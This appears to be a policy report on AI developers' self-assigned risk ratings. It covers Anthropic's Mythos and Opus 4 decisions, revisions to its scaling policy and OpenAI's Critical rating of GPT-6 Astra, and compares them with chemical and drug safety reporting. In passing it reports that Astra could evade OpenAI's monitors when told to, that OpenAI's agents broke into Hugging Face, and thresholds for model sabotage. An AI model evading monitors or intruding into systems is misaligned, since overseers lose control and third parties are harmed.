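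So the warning was largely right about exploits and may have overstated the advance in finding flaws. The possible overstatement matters less because exploits were a main reason for holding the model back. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. They published this explanation in May, after critics had attacked the weaker claim about finding flaws, but Anthropic's April report had already emphasised exploits.

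Anthropic plausibly gained attention and customers from the warning. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access to such models concentrates control in a few companies, which would also suit Anthropic. But the company gave up public sales of its best model and supplied much of the public record that could have supported the export-control order against it. Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, but the independent tests make it unlikely that the core of the warning was exaggerated.

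### The precautionary rating of Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. The company could no longer rule out that the model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, although it had not concluded that the model could do so.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If they could not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". According to a footnote, this could happen well before a model was demonstrably close to the threshold. Anthropic's own leaders decided whether the evidence was good enough.

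Later testing suggests that Opus 4 probably lacked the ability. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos as far more capable than its earlier models, yet still found it "hard to be confident" about whether Mythos met nearly the same threshold. If there was doubt about Mythos, Opus 4, a much weaker model from eleven months earlier, is unlikely to have qualified. Anthropic eventually concluded that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

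This does not make the 2025 decision an over-classification. Anthropic announced that it could not rule out the ability to help novices build weapons, and the later tests do not contradict that. But an official who had cited the decision as proof that AI could already give such help would probably have been wrong.

Acting early made the company look careful, but it also had real drawbacks, including filters that can block legitimate biology questions. The rule predated the test results, and it required the higher rating once the company had admitted its doubt. Caution therefore explains the decision better than strategy does. The company still had to judge how much doubt was too much, and a company that wanted a lower rating could have accepted more doubt.

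### Rules that changed shortly before they mattered

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. ASL-3 security aims to stop criminals and other attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from these attackers. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Sophisticated insiders included any who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

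Anthropic called this a "minor revision" on its updates page. In the changelog, it reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also reasoned that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. This argument has a gap, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online could give many people an unguarded model. Still, Anthropic defended the revision with an argument about threats, and it published that argument with a marked-up copy of the changes.

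Anthropic had a clear motive for narrowing the standard. If it had needed ASL-3 safeguards and could not provide them or an equivalent, its policy would have required it to withdraw the model or even delete the weights. But the change did not lower the model's rating. In the payoff model, it lowered C, the cost of a high rating, and so may have made it easier for the company to give one. A stricter standard might have tempted Anthropic to decide that Opus 4 was safe enough for the old safeguards, and critics who see the narrower standard as evasion have to allow for that possibility.

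Three later revisions also came close to events that they affected:

| Revision took effect | What changed | What happened nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security excluded more insiders | 22 May: Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for automated AI research and its section on cyber operations | 10 February: the company said the lower threshold was getting hard to rule out. 24 February: staff began using an early Mythos |
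| 2 April 2026 | The remaining research threshold referred to AI progress as a whole, not to researchers' productivity | 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos, which it judged to be below the threshold |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | 9 June: the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

The February revision was the largest. Until then, a model met Anthropic's lower research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold, but conceded that ruling out that it did required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's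 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept only the higher threshold, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. GovAI notes that the new policy contains no commitment to write an affirmative case.

Version 3.0 dropped a threshold that Anthropic was close to crossing. The company had already done work similar to what that threshold required when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for models with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, and Anthropic decided that Mythos and some earlier models met it. The new threshold mainly requires the company to describe the models, its monitoring and the overall risk.

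Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy around the time staff began using Mythos, which looks suspicious, but the previous policy had listed them only as an ability to watch, with no fixed threshold or safeguards. GovAI found no explanation for the removal in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic might consider cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic then held Mythos back because of its hacking ability, although no threshold required this, which makes it less likely that the company had dropped the topic to avoid restrictions.

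Version 3.0 could be read to mean that AI had to double the rate of progress or only that it had to double researchers' productivity. In the April revision, Anthropic chose the rate of progress, which is probably harder to double because faster researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. It said the change did not significantly affect the substance. Five days later it announced a model whose gains were above the previous trend. It attributed those gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research and held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

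Anthropic said its May revision of the wording would "better track the threat model of concern". At the time of Mythos Preview, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable group make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. By Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the threshold as functionally replacing rare expert talent, which sounds harder to meet. It judged that Mythos 5.1 did not meet the threshold.

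The timing is weaker evidence than the table suggests. If a company releases a major model every two months, a revision date picked at random has nearly a one-in-four chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. A company acting in good faith would also revise its rules around the time of new tests, because staff discover what is wrong with a threshold when they try to apply it to a new model. It is more telling that each of these changes made it easier for the company to stay within its policy. A company that was only correcting mistakes should sometimes find that a threshold is too high. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is one example, but its consequences are light.

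### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 also dropped the implied promise that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The company said that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, such as protection against theft by well-resourced states. GovAI observes that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitments about future ones.

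The old promise had always allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. By version 2.2, a footnote let it consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

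Under Version 3.0, Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model depends on its competitors. If it has a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay the model until it has a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay its own work until its safeguards match theirs. Otherwise, it promises to make a significant effort to adopt any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a comparable cost, but not necessarily to delay.

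These clauses give a company a reason to bias its assessment of its rivals as well as of its own model. Anthropic could relax its safeguards under the old footnote if it judged a competitor dangerous, and it avoids the duty to delay under the new policy if it judges that it has no clear lead. These judgements are even harder for outsiders to check than a capability rating, because they depend on what other companies have not yet released. The mistaken estimate of Mythos's lead shows how uncertain they can be.

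According to GovAI, one reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This is the best evidence of a motive for under-classification in any of these cases, since it comes from the company itself, but it does not establish that Anthropic ever acted on that incentive. GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first but came to think that honesty about the constraints was better than promises the company would not keep.

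### Late and missing system cards

A company can also protect a rating from scrutiny by publishing its evidence late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. Google had described the March release as experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both explanations seem reasonable, but each relied on a category the company had defined itself.

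Anthropic publishes more than most AI companies, but it has faced a similar complaint. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed a deadline in its own policy. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must explain how the model changes its latest risk assessment. The dispute is about when deployment took place. Anthropic treats it as having happened by the announcement on 7 April. A short delay would have made little practical difference while so few people had access. But a deadline is one of the few promises in a safety framework that outsiders can easily check, and even here the answer depends partly on how the company defines “deployment”.

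### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

OpenAI raised Astra's rating within a month. It reached its "cannot rule out" finding on the night of 6 August 2026 and announced it the next day. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI published evidence for the higher finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give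 an ordinary user account full control.

This is impressive, but it does not obviously satisfy the first definition of Critical, which requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The published examples come from one browser, one operating system and one set of browser flaws. OpenAI's plain-language summary is looser than the definition, because a model that works "without a person guiding each step" could still have a person guiding some steps. The browser attack might qualify under the second definition, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets, but the announcement does not make clear how much the experts directed the model. OpenAI based its conclusion on its whole investigation and may have had better evidence than it published.

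Little of the evidence came from outside OpenAI. In August the company promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but the September announcements include no results from them. Outsiders helped look for ways around the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Their work is useful for judging residual risk but doesn't establish whether the model belonged in the Critical tier. The warning about Mythos, which had no formal cyber tier, was therefore backed by better independent evidence than these announcements provide for Astra's rating.

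Because of the rating, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It also added monitoring that used significant computing power, and it warned customers that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work.

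Some of the delay had another cause. OpenAI had already paused certain training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It held back larger training runs for future versions for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. Attributing all of this to the Critical rating would overstate how much delay such a rating causes.

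OpenAI also stood to gain from a Critical rating. When it released Astra on 3 September, it described the model in consecutive sentences as the most capable it had ever broadly deployed and as its first to reach the Critical level. A customer who needs to find flaws might take the rating as a recommendation. Altman's complaint about fear-based marketing could now apply to his own company. The innocent explanation is that OpenAI had a preliminary result in August, ran more tests and became more confident. The sequence fits that account well, and a company that only wanted publicity could have announced at the start that the model "meets" the Critical level.

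It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough for release. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks meant to get help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have stopped the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, as Senator Blumenthal noted, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

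### Has a top rating become cheaper to assign?

Before Astra, a developer could reasonably have feared that a Critical rating would keep a model off the market for a long time. OpenAI then released Astra two days after confirming its Critical rating. The company did not have to weaken its framework to do this, because its rules had always allowed release if the safeguards were sufficient. Still, an actual release reassures a sales department more than the rule alone.

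Anthropic's biological risk ratings fit the same pattern. In 2025, a high rating meant that the company had to build new safeguards. By the time it definitely found that Mythos 5.1 met the threshold for known weapons, those safeguards were in place, and its policy mainly required it to maintain or improve them. Anthropic had explained in the Mythos Preview system card that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the protections already exist. The definite rating thus came when it required much less new work from the company. However, Mythos 5.1 was also more capable than its predecessors, which is enough to explain the rating.

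Lowering the cost of a high rating can make companies more honest. In the earlier payoff example, the company was honest if the chance of discovery was at least 0.2. If the cost of a high rating fell from 100 to 30, a chance of 0.025 would be enough. Officials who want companies to tell them about dangerous models should therefore welcome a lower cost.

A company has a reason to exaggerate if a high rating costs it less than the benefit, which was 20 in that example. At a cost of 10, the company would gain 10 by rating a harmless model high, unless it expected to lose at least that much for exaggerating. Every model would then be rated Critical, and legislators would learn very little from the rating. One release is not enough to show this is happening, especially as models are becoming more capable. Better evidence would be a company giving its top rating to a model that independent testers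 found no more dangerous than an older, lower-rated one.

### The ratings that never become cases

Anthropic appears in most of these cases partly because it publishes old versions of its policy, marks the changes and admits when its judgements have become subjective. A critic can compare two dated documents and find that the company narrowed a standard eight days before it needed the change. A developer that overwrote its old policy would look better because nobody could make that comparison.

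Comparing companies' scores gives some protection against this mistake. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded the leading companies on their safety practices and ranked Anthropic first, although with an overall grade of only C+. Anthropic also had the longest list of documented revisions. These grades help compare what companies promise and disclose, but they do not test whether a particular model is in the right tier, and a company could misapply an excellent framework.

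The cases are better evidence of opportunity and motive than of intent. Anthropic could rewrite its own thresholds and acknowledged having a reason not to cross them. OpenAI could choose when to change "cannot rule out" to "meets", and it had a product to sell. To show that either company chose a rating for gain, an investigator would need evidence such as an early draft with a different tier, or messages in which staff discussed the commercial consequences before the test results. Courts and regulators can demand such documents, but the public usually cannot.

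Ratings that are too low are especially likely to go unnoticed. Rivals, reporters and government testers examine an alarming claim like the one about Mythos and soon find its weak points. Hardly anyone examines a low rating, and a company that never ran the relevant test may have no rating to publish. Models that a company uses only internally can be even harder for outsiders to scrutinize. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it, and AISI might never have tested the model if Anthropic had kept it internal.

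## Observational studies of chemical hazard labelling

Chemical companies have rated the danger of their own products for decades, and inspectors have checked thousands of those ratings. The inspectors' findings give some idea of how often self-ratings are wrong, including low ratings, which hardly anyone checks in AI. The main difference from AI is that governments wrote the chemical hazard scale, so a supplier decides only where its product falls on it.

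### How a supplier classifies a chemical

The scale comes from the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a United Nations scheme that groups hazards into classes, such as acute toxicity or carcinogenicity, and divides most classes into categories. In the United States, the Hazard Communication Standard applies the GHS to workplace chemicals. The EU's Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP) Regulation applies it to consumer products as well. Under both laws, the manufacturer or importer classifies the chemical from available data and generally does not have to run new tests for health hazards.

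The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) helps run the EU system. Its *REF-6 Project Report* (2019) lists a supplier's duties under CLP. The supplier must collect the available information, compare it with the legal criteria, assign a class and category, and write the label. It must keep its evidence for at least ten years after it last supplies the product. Professional customers also get a safety data sheet, a longer document on the product's ingredients, dangers and safe handling.

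For some hazards, a single number determines the category. The category for acute oral toxicity depends on the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals. The boundary between Categories 3 and 4 is 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A substance with an LD50 of 250 falls in Category 3 and its label carries a skull and crossbones, while one with an LD50 of 350 falls in Category 4 and gets an exclamation mark. The GHS also has a Category 5 for less toxic substances, but the EU left it out, according to slides from ECHA (2025). Classifying carcinogens takes more judgement. Category 1B is for substances presumed to cause cancer in people, usually on animal evidence, and Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens.

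A hazard category describes the harm a substance can do, regardless of exposure, so it is more like an AI developer's capability tier than an estimate of residual risk.

The EU itself decides how some substances are classified. After a proposal and a public consultation, ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee gives an opinion and the European Commission adopts a harmonised classification. Suppliers must use it, according to Cyprus's Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance, which says the process often concerns the most hazardous substances. A harmonised classification may not cover every hazard, so Vincent (2025), in *"Harmonized" classifications vs. "proposed by a REACh dossier"*, advises suppliers to complete it themselves where necessary. The US standard has no equivalent list of official classifications.

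### When a category triggers other laws

A chemical's category is the closest parallel to an AI tier that officials cite, because it can trigger other laws. The EU's Seveso III Directive, which aims to prevent major industrial accidents, uses CLP categories to decide which sites it covers. For acute toxicity, the threshold is 5 tonnes of a substance in the most severe category and 50 tonnes in the next. A company that stores 10 tonnes is therefore covered if the substance is in Category 1 but may not be if it is in Category 2. If the substance has no harmonised classification, whether the directive applies depends on a supplier's own rating.

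The strictest product bans mostly depend on the official classification. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, bars sales to the general public of listed Category 1A and 1B carcinogens above set concentrations, and the list is drawn from the EU's official "harmonised" classifications. A supplier can't avoid the ban by rating its product low, so it has more reason to fight the official decision. After the European Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens in 2020, producers openly disputed the evidence in court. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2025.

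### Why suppliers rate the same substance differently

ECHA publishes suppliers' classifications in an inventory that opened in February 2012. ECHA (2012) announced that some companies had classified the same substance differently, and that it had not checked the quality of the entries. The inventory now holds seven million classifications for around 350,000 substances, or about 20 per substance, according to Textination's *ECHA launches revamped Classification and Labelling Inventory*. About 4,400 of these classifications are harmonised. The Cypriot ministry puts the number of substances with a harmonised classification at about 8,000, or about 2% of the substances in the inventory. Its figure may be higher because one entry can cover several substances.

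Most substances in the inventory carry numerous different classifications, according to *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a page by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. Products with the same name often differ in their impurities, additives or physical form, which can change the correct classification, so these differences don't all indicate errors. But if two suppliers classify exactly the same product differently, at least one of them is wrong.

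Take hydrotreated light naphtha, a petroleum product. Its harmonised classification includes Category 1B for cancer, but a note in CLP lets a supplier leave that out if the product contains less than 0.1% benzene. Suppose four suppliers notify it to ECHA:

| Supplier | Benzene content | Notified as a carcinogen? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | No | Correct |
| B | 0.3% | Yes | Correct |
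| C | 0.05% | Yes | Cautious: the evidence does not require it |
| D | 0.3%, but D never measured it | No | Wrong |

A reader of the inventory would see two notifications for each classification and couldn't tell A from D or B from C. DGUV confirms that readers cannot normally infer the reasons for a discrepancy from the inventory. An inspector who measured the benzene could identify the one wrong rating. To tell whether D was careless or strategic, the inspector would also need to know why D never measured it.

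HSA's *C&L Inventory*, by Ireland's regulator, tells suppliers to make every effort to settle such differences among themselves, but accepts that there can be legitimate reasons not to agree. Under a 2024 revision of CLP, a supplier whose classification is less severe than the most severe one in the inventory now has to give a reason. This would help to expose D, although D could simply write "different composition". The duty is also one-sided, because A has to justify a less severe classification than C's, while C doesn't have to justify its overcautious one.

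The revision also lets the Commission initiate proposals for harmonised classifications and changes how suppliers classify substances with several constituents. While the revision was still a proposal, the German chemical industry association objected to the second change, arguing that the new definition did not match the one in REACH and would create legal uncertainty, which could produce more conflicting ratings (VCI, 2023). In 2025 the EU postponed several of the revision's labelling rules to 2028.

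Separate rules from 2023 added hazard classes for hormone disruption and for substances that persist in the environment. Regulators are already using them. ChemRadar's *ECHA is Soliciting Feedback on the Hazard Classification of 11 Substances* (2026) reported that ECHA consulted the public in early 2026 on melamine as both a possible danger to reproduction and a persistent, mobile substance. A classification that was complete a few years ago may therefore be incomplete today, without any change in the substance or the supplier's honesty.

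### What inspectors found

Inspections come closer to measuring error. In 2018 authorities in 28 countries checked 3,391 hazardous mixtures, such as cleaning products and paints, from 1,620 companies. ECHA's report on the project gives these results:

| Item checked | Number with a result | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of the mixture | 3,109 | 17% |
| Safety data sheet | 3,134 | 33% |
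| Label | 3,189 | 33% |
| Use of the harmonised classification for a substance | 151 | 9% |

An earlier project found problems in 52% of safety data sheets, so their quality may have improved. ECHA warns that the results may not represent the whole market, because each country chose its own companies and products.

The 17% could be too high or too low. If inspectors picked mixtures that looked suspicious, the true rate in the market would be lower, because inspectors tend to find more errors when they know where to look. For example, ECHA sent national authorities 22 suspected cases of suppliers not following a harmonised classification. The authorities inspected 11 and found that about half were violations, compared with 9% of all the substances checked. The true rate could also be higher than 17%, because inspectors relied on the ingredients listed in the safety data sheet for 90% of the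 mixtures. If a supplier had left out a hazardous ingredient, the mixture's classification could have looked correct when it was wrong. Inspectors found errors in the ingredients section of 467 sheets, so some suppliers may have left out hazardous ingredients.

The 17% doesn't show whether suppliers rated their products too high or too low. An online commentary, *Is industry really classifying and labelling hazardous mixtures incorrectly*, points out that ECHA's questionnaire had no question about this. Where inspectors found a problem with a hazard pictogram, it was missing in 47% of cases and wrong in 38%. This is only weak evidence that suppliers tended to rate their products too low, because a missing pictogram may be a printing mistake on a product that the supplier had classified correctly.

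Ignorance probably explains a good part of the errors. Three-quarters of the companies were small or medium-sized. About half of the mixtures carried a classification that another company in the supply chain had produced, so one mistake can spread to many firms that had no intention of misleading anyone. Even where the EU had already published an ingredient's classification, 7% of the mixtures had a safety data sheet that gave a different one. Differences in expert judgement can't explain much of that, because the supplier only had to copy the official entry.

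Nearly half of the violations among the 151 substances concerned serious long-term hazards such as cancer, reproductive harm and allergic sensitisation. Harmonised classifications mostly concern these hazards, so even random errors would tend to involve them. The high proportion therefore does not by itself show that suppliers play down the worst dangers.

ECHA also checks the registration dossiers in which companies submit their data under REACH. Since 2020 the law has required it to check at least 20% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, up from 5%. These checks can reveal that a company never supplied a required study, which an inspector looking only at the label would miss.

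An American check of pollution reports did show the direction of the errors, which was towards under-reporting. Large facilities must report their releases of a listed chemical if they use more than a threshold amount, and they decide for themselves whether they have crossed it. *Commons Ignorance*, a 2004 law article by Wagner, cites a study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of the 1996 reports. Facilities made the right threshold decision for 95% of chemicals, but they correctly reported only 88% of the chemicals that were over the threshold. They also understated releases into the air and waste sent elsewhere, in some cases by as much as half.

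The facilities based most of their estimates on purchase or inventory records, so many of the errors may have been honest. But honest errors should sometimes be too high, and these were systematically low. The gap between the two accuracy figures also matters for AI. If 90 of 100 models are harmless and a developer rates all of them low-risk, 90% of its ratings are correct, but it has missed every dangerous model.

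### Needless warnings under Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, gives companies the opposite incentive. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. It doesn't have to warn about a carcinogen if the exposure poses no significant risk, which the state defines as at most one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. But if someone sues, the business has to prove that the exposure is that low.

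A business that omits a required warning can face penalties of up to $2,500 per violation per day. Private citizens and groups can sue in the public interest, keep a quarter of the penalty and often recover their lawyers' fees. A needless warning usually brings no penalty, and a sign may cost less than a laboratory test. In the earlier payoff model's terms, a high rating costs very little and a low one is risky even when correct, so many businesses warn without finding out whether they need to.

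Needless warnings are also hard to count, because a business that warns doesn't have to measure the exposure. Coffee warnings are a well-documented example. Roasting produces small amounts of acrylamide, which California lists as a carcinogen, and in 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled against coffee sellers that had not posted warnings. The following year the state adopted a rule that exposure to the chemicals created by roasting and brewing coffee poses no significant cancer risk, so by its own assessment the warnings cafés had posted were unnecessary.

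Suppose 10 of 100 products exceed the safe level, and those 10 carry a warning along with 70 others. A product with a warning then has a one-in-eight chance of exceeding the level, barely more than the one-in-ten chance for a product picked at random. Shoppers would learn more from a missing warning, since all 20 products without one are safe.

Some large companies apparently think people still heed the warnings. In 2012 Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had their suppliers change the caramel colouring in their colas, which would otherwise have needed a cancer warning in California. A famous brand may lose sales over such a label, but a car park with a sign at the entrance probably won't lose many drivers, so a needless warning is cheap only for some sellers. To make the warnings more informative, California has required most full-length ones to name at least one chemical since 2018, and it has since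 extended this rule to the short form.

Companies also overuse confidentiality claims, which they can make when they send information to the EPA. A report summarised by EDF, an environmental advocacy group, found that companies made these claims in about 70% of their notices about new chemicals between 1979 and 1982, and in 92% by 1990. They had learned that an unjustified claim had few consequences.

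### The EPA's amnesty for late reports

The best evidence on serious dangers that companies kept to themselves comes from section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Since 1977, this section has required companies to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical poses a substantial risk. According to Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson's *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), Congress doubted that companies would volunteer such information, partly because of evidence that the asbestos industry had kept health effects secret.

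The evidence need not be conclusive, and a significant increase in tumours in an animal study is enough. By 1991 the EPA had found companies "wrongly discounting" such results. They weighed an alarming study against the rest of the evidence, decided the overall risk was low and did not report the study. Companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation of the reporting requirement, and that its heavy penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The agency denied changing anything but offered them a deal, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991).

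A company that joined had to search its files and submit every study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. In return, the EPA would not pursue it further over those studies. A company that held back such a study still faced the ordinary penalties.

The cap gave companies with large archives a strong incentive to disclose everything. A company that submitted only animal studies would reach the $1 million cap at its 167th study and pay nothing for further studies. With 500 such studies, it would pay an average of $2,000 each. The EPA used a cap again in a later settlement with Hewlett-Packard. The company paid the full $600,000 after an audit in 2001, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

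EPA at first required companies to agree that each study they submitted was a violation. In April 1991 it let them submit studies without admitting or denying a violation, and gave them more time. Hathaway and colleagues report that about 125 companies registered and submitted thousands of studies by the time the first phase ended in October 1992. EPA's *Basic Information* lists a total of about 16,500 section 8(e) reports from 1977 to September 2006, or roughly 550 a year, so even 2,000 studies would have been more than three years' worth.

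These studies don't prove that companies deliberately hid thousands of dangers. Some companies probably sent in doubtful studies to be safe, especially after they reached the cap. Hathaway and colleagues write that the EPA and industry did not share an understanding of what the law required.

The planned second phase, on pollution of soil, water and air, supports that explanation, because companies could hardly have been strategic about a rule that the EPA itself found unclear. Companies asked what they had to report, and the EPA concluded that its guidance needed clarification. It suspended that part of the guidance in 1991 and proposed new versions in 1993 and 1995. It then decided that the final version would differ too much from the old one to apply to past conduct, so it dropped the second phase, according to EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification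 and Reporting Guidance* (2003).

That excuse is weaker for tumours and birth defects, where the EPA's position was clearer. Some companies also had a strong motive to keep quiet. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, without admitting liability, to settle the agency's claims that it had withheld information for many years about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. Reporting a hazard could also lead to a product being withdrawn. In the late 1990s, section 8(e) reports showed that PFOS, a related chemical used in stain repellents, was present in people and wildlife worldwide. Its US manufacturer stopped making it after talks with the EPA, which then restricted about 270 related chemicals, as former agency officials recount in *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016).

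Companies also worry about publicity. Eve Gartner, an environmental lawyer, told The Intercept (2021) that it is "not easy to keep selling your chemicals" once people know they probably cause serious disease. The EPA stopped publishing companies' reports of substantial risk in January 2019 and withheld information on more than 1,200 chemicals, according to SEJ's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals*. Close observers suspected pressure from industry. If they were right, companies were still obeying the duty to report while limiting the damage an honest report could do to their business.

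The amnesty could bring out only studies that already existed. Under TSCA, the EPA generally needed some evidence of risk before it could order a company to test a chemical, so a company that had never tested its chemical could argue that there was no reason to start. Wagner thinks this may help explain why no toxicity information existed for 80% of the 45,000 products on the market before 1984. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

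The incentive reverses when regulators assume the worst. The EPA assumes by default that even the smallest dose of many carcinogens does some harm. Companies have responded by funding research into how chemicals cause cancer, because the results could only lead to a more favourable assessment than the default.

### How far the chemical evidence applies to AI

Both chemical suppliers and AI developers usually know more about their products than regulators do, and both may face restrictions because of the category they choose. The evidence on chemical companies' incentives therefore applies fairly well to AI. Chemical companies issued needless warnings where these cost little and handed over old studies when the EPA limited the penalty, and AI developers could plausibly respond to similar incentives in the same way.

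The error rates in chemical labelling are a poor guide to those in AI companies' risk ratings. Most of the companies that inspectors visited in 2018 were small, and many had copied someone else's classification. The leading AI developers employ experts and wrote their own scales, so they are much less likely to misunderstand the rules, but they may still be wrong about what a model can do. Toxicologists have standard methods, and a sound animal study from 1980 can still be useful because the substance has not changed. A test of an AI model, however, can become outdated within months if someone finds a better way to prompt it.

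Regulators can also compare the hazard classifications that many suppliers give the same substance, whereas an AI model normally has one developer and so only one self-rating. An outside tester such as the UK's AI Security Institute can compare several companies' models by running the same test on each, but this doesn't show how different companies would rate the same model.

There are also far fewer AI models to check than chemical mixtures. In a random sample of 3,109 mixtures, a 17% error rate would have a margin of error of just over one percentage point. If inspectors checked ten AI models and found two in the wrong tier, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%.

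## Observational studies of drug and medical device safety reporting

Medical companies both over-report and understate harm to patients. Companies that test new drugs in the United States send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thousands of uninformative urgent warnings, while medical device reports often list patients' deaths under less serious categories. As with chemicals, a government wrote the categories, and the company usually decides which one applies.

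### How a trial sponsor decides what is urgent

The company in charge of a drug trial is its sponsor, and the doctors who run it at each site are the investigators. Investigators must tell the sponsor about every serious adverse event, meaning serious harm to a participant, whether or not the drug caused it. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the sponsor must then send an urgent report if the event passes three tests:

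1. It is serious. Death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity and birth defects all count. If either the investigator or the sponsor considers an event serious, it passes.
2. It is unexpected. The sponsor compares the event with the investigator brochure, a document the sponsor writes about the drug's known effects. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, a case in which liver tissue dies is unexpected because it is more severe.
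3. There is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it. The sponsor makes this judgement too.

The report goes to the FDA and to every investigator using the drug. It is due within 15 days, or within seven if the event was fatal or life-threatening.

The third test is the hardest. A single case of a rare liver injury that drugs are known to cause meets it, but a single heart attack in a trial of an osteoporosis drug does not, because elderly people have heart attacks anyway. The sponsor has to compare how often heart attacks occur in the drug and placebo groups. If 25 of 1,000 people on the drug have one, compared with ten of 1,000 on the placebo, the sponsor should report the difference, although no single heart attack would have justified a report.

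### The FDA rejected "cannot be ruled out"

In 2003 the FDA proposed a much lower bar for the third test. Sponsors would have had to report a serious, unexpected event whenever a link to the drug "cannot be ruled out", which is close to the wording AI developers use for precautionary classifications. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010) reports that nearly all the comments on the definition opposed it. Critics argued that nobody can completely rule out a link, so sponsors would report almost everything, which would make real dangers harder to spot and investigators less vigilant. Three comments supported the proposal as a cautious approach.

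The FDA agreed with the critics, and its 2010 final rule requires some evidence of a causal link. The agency explained that sponsors were already reporting events probably caused by the patient's disease. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), an article by FDA officials, attributes this partly to the old requirements, which were not specific about the reporting threshold.

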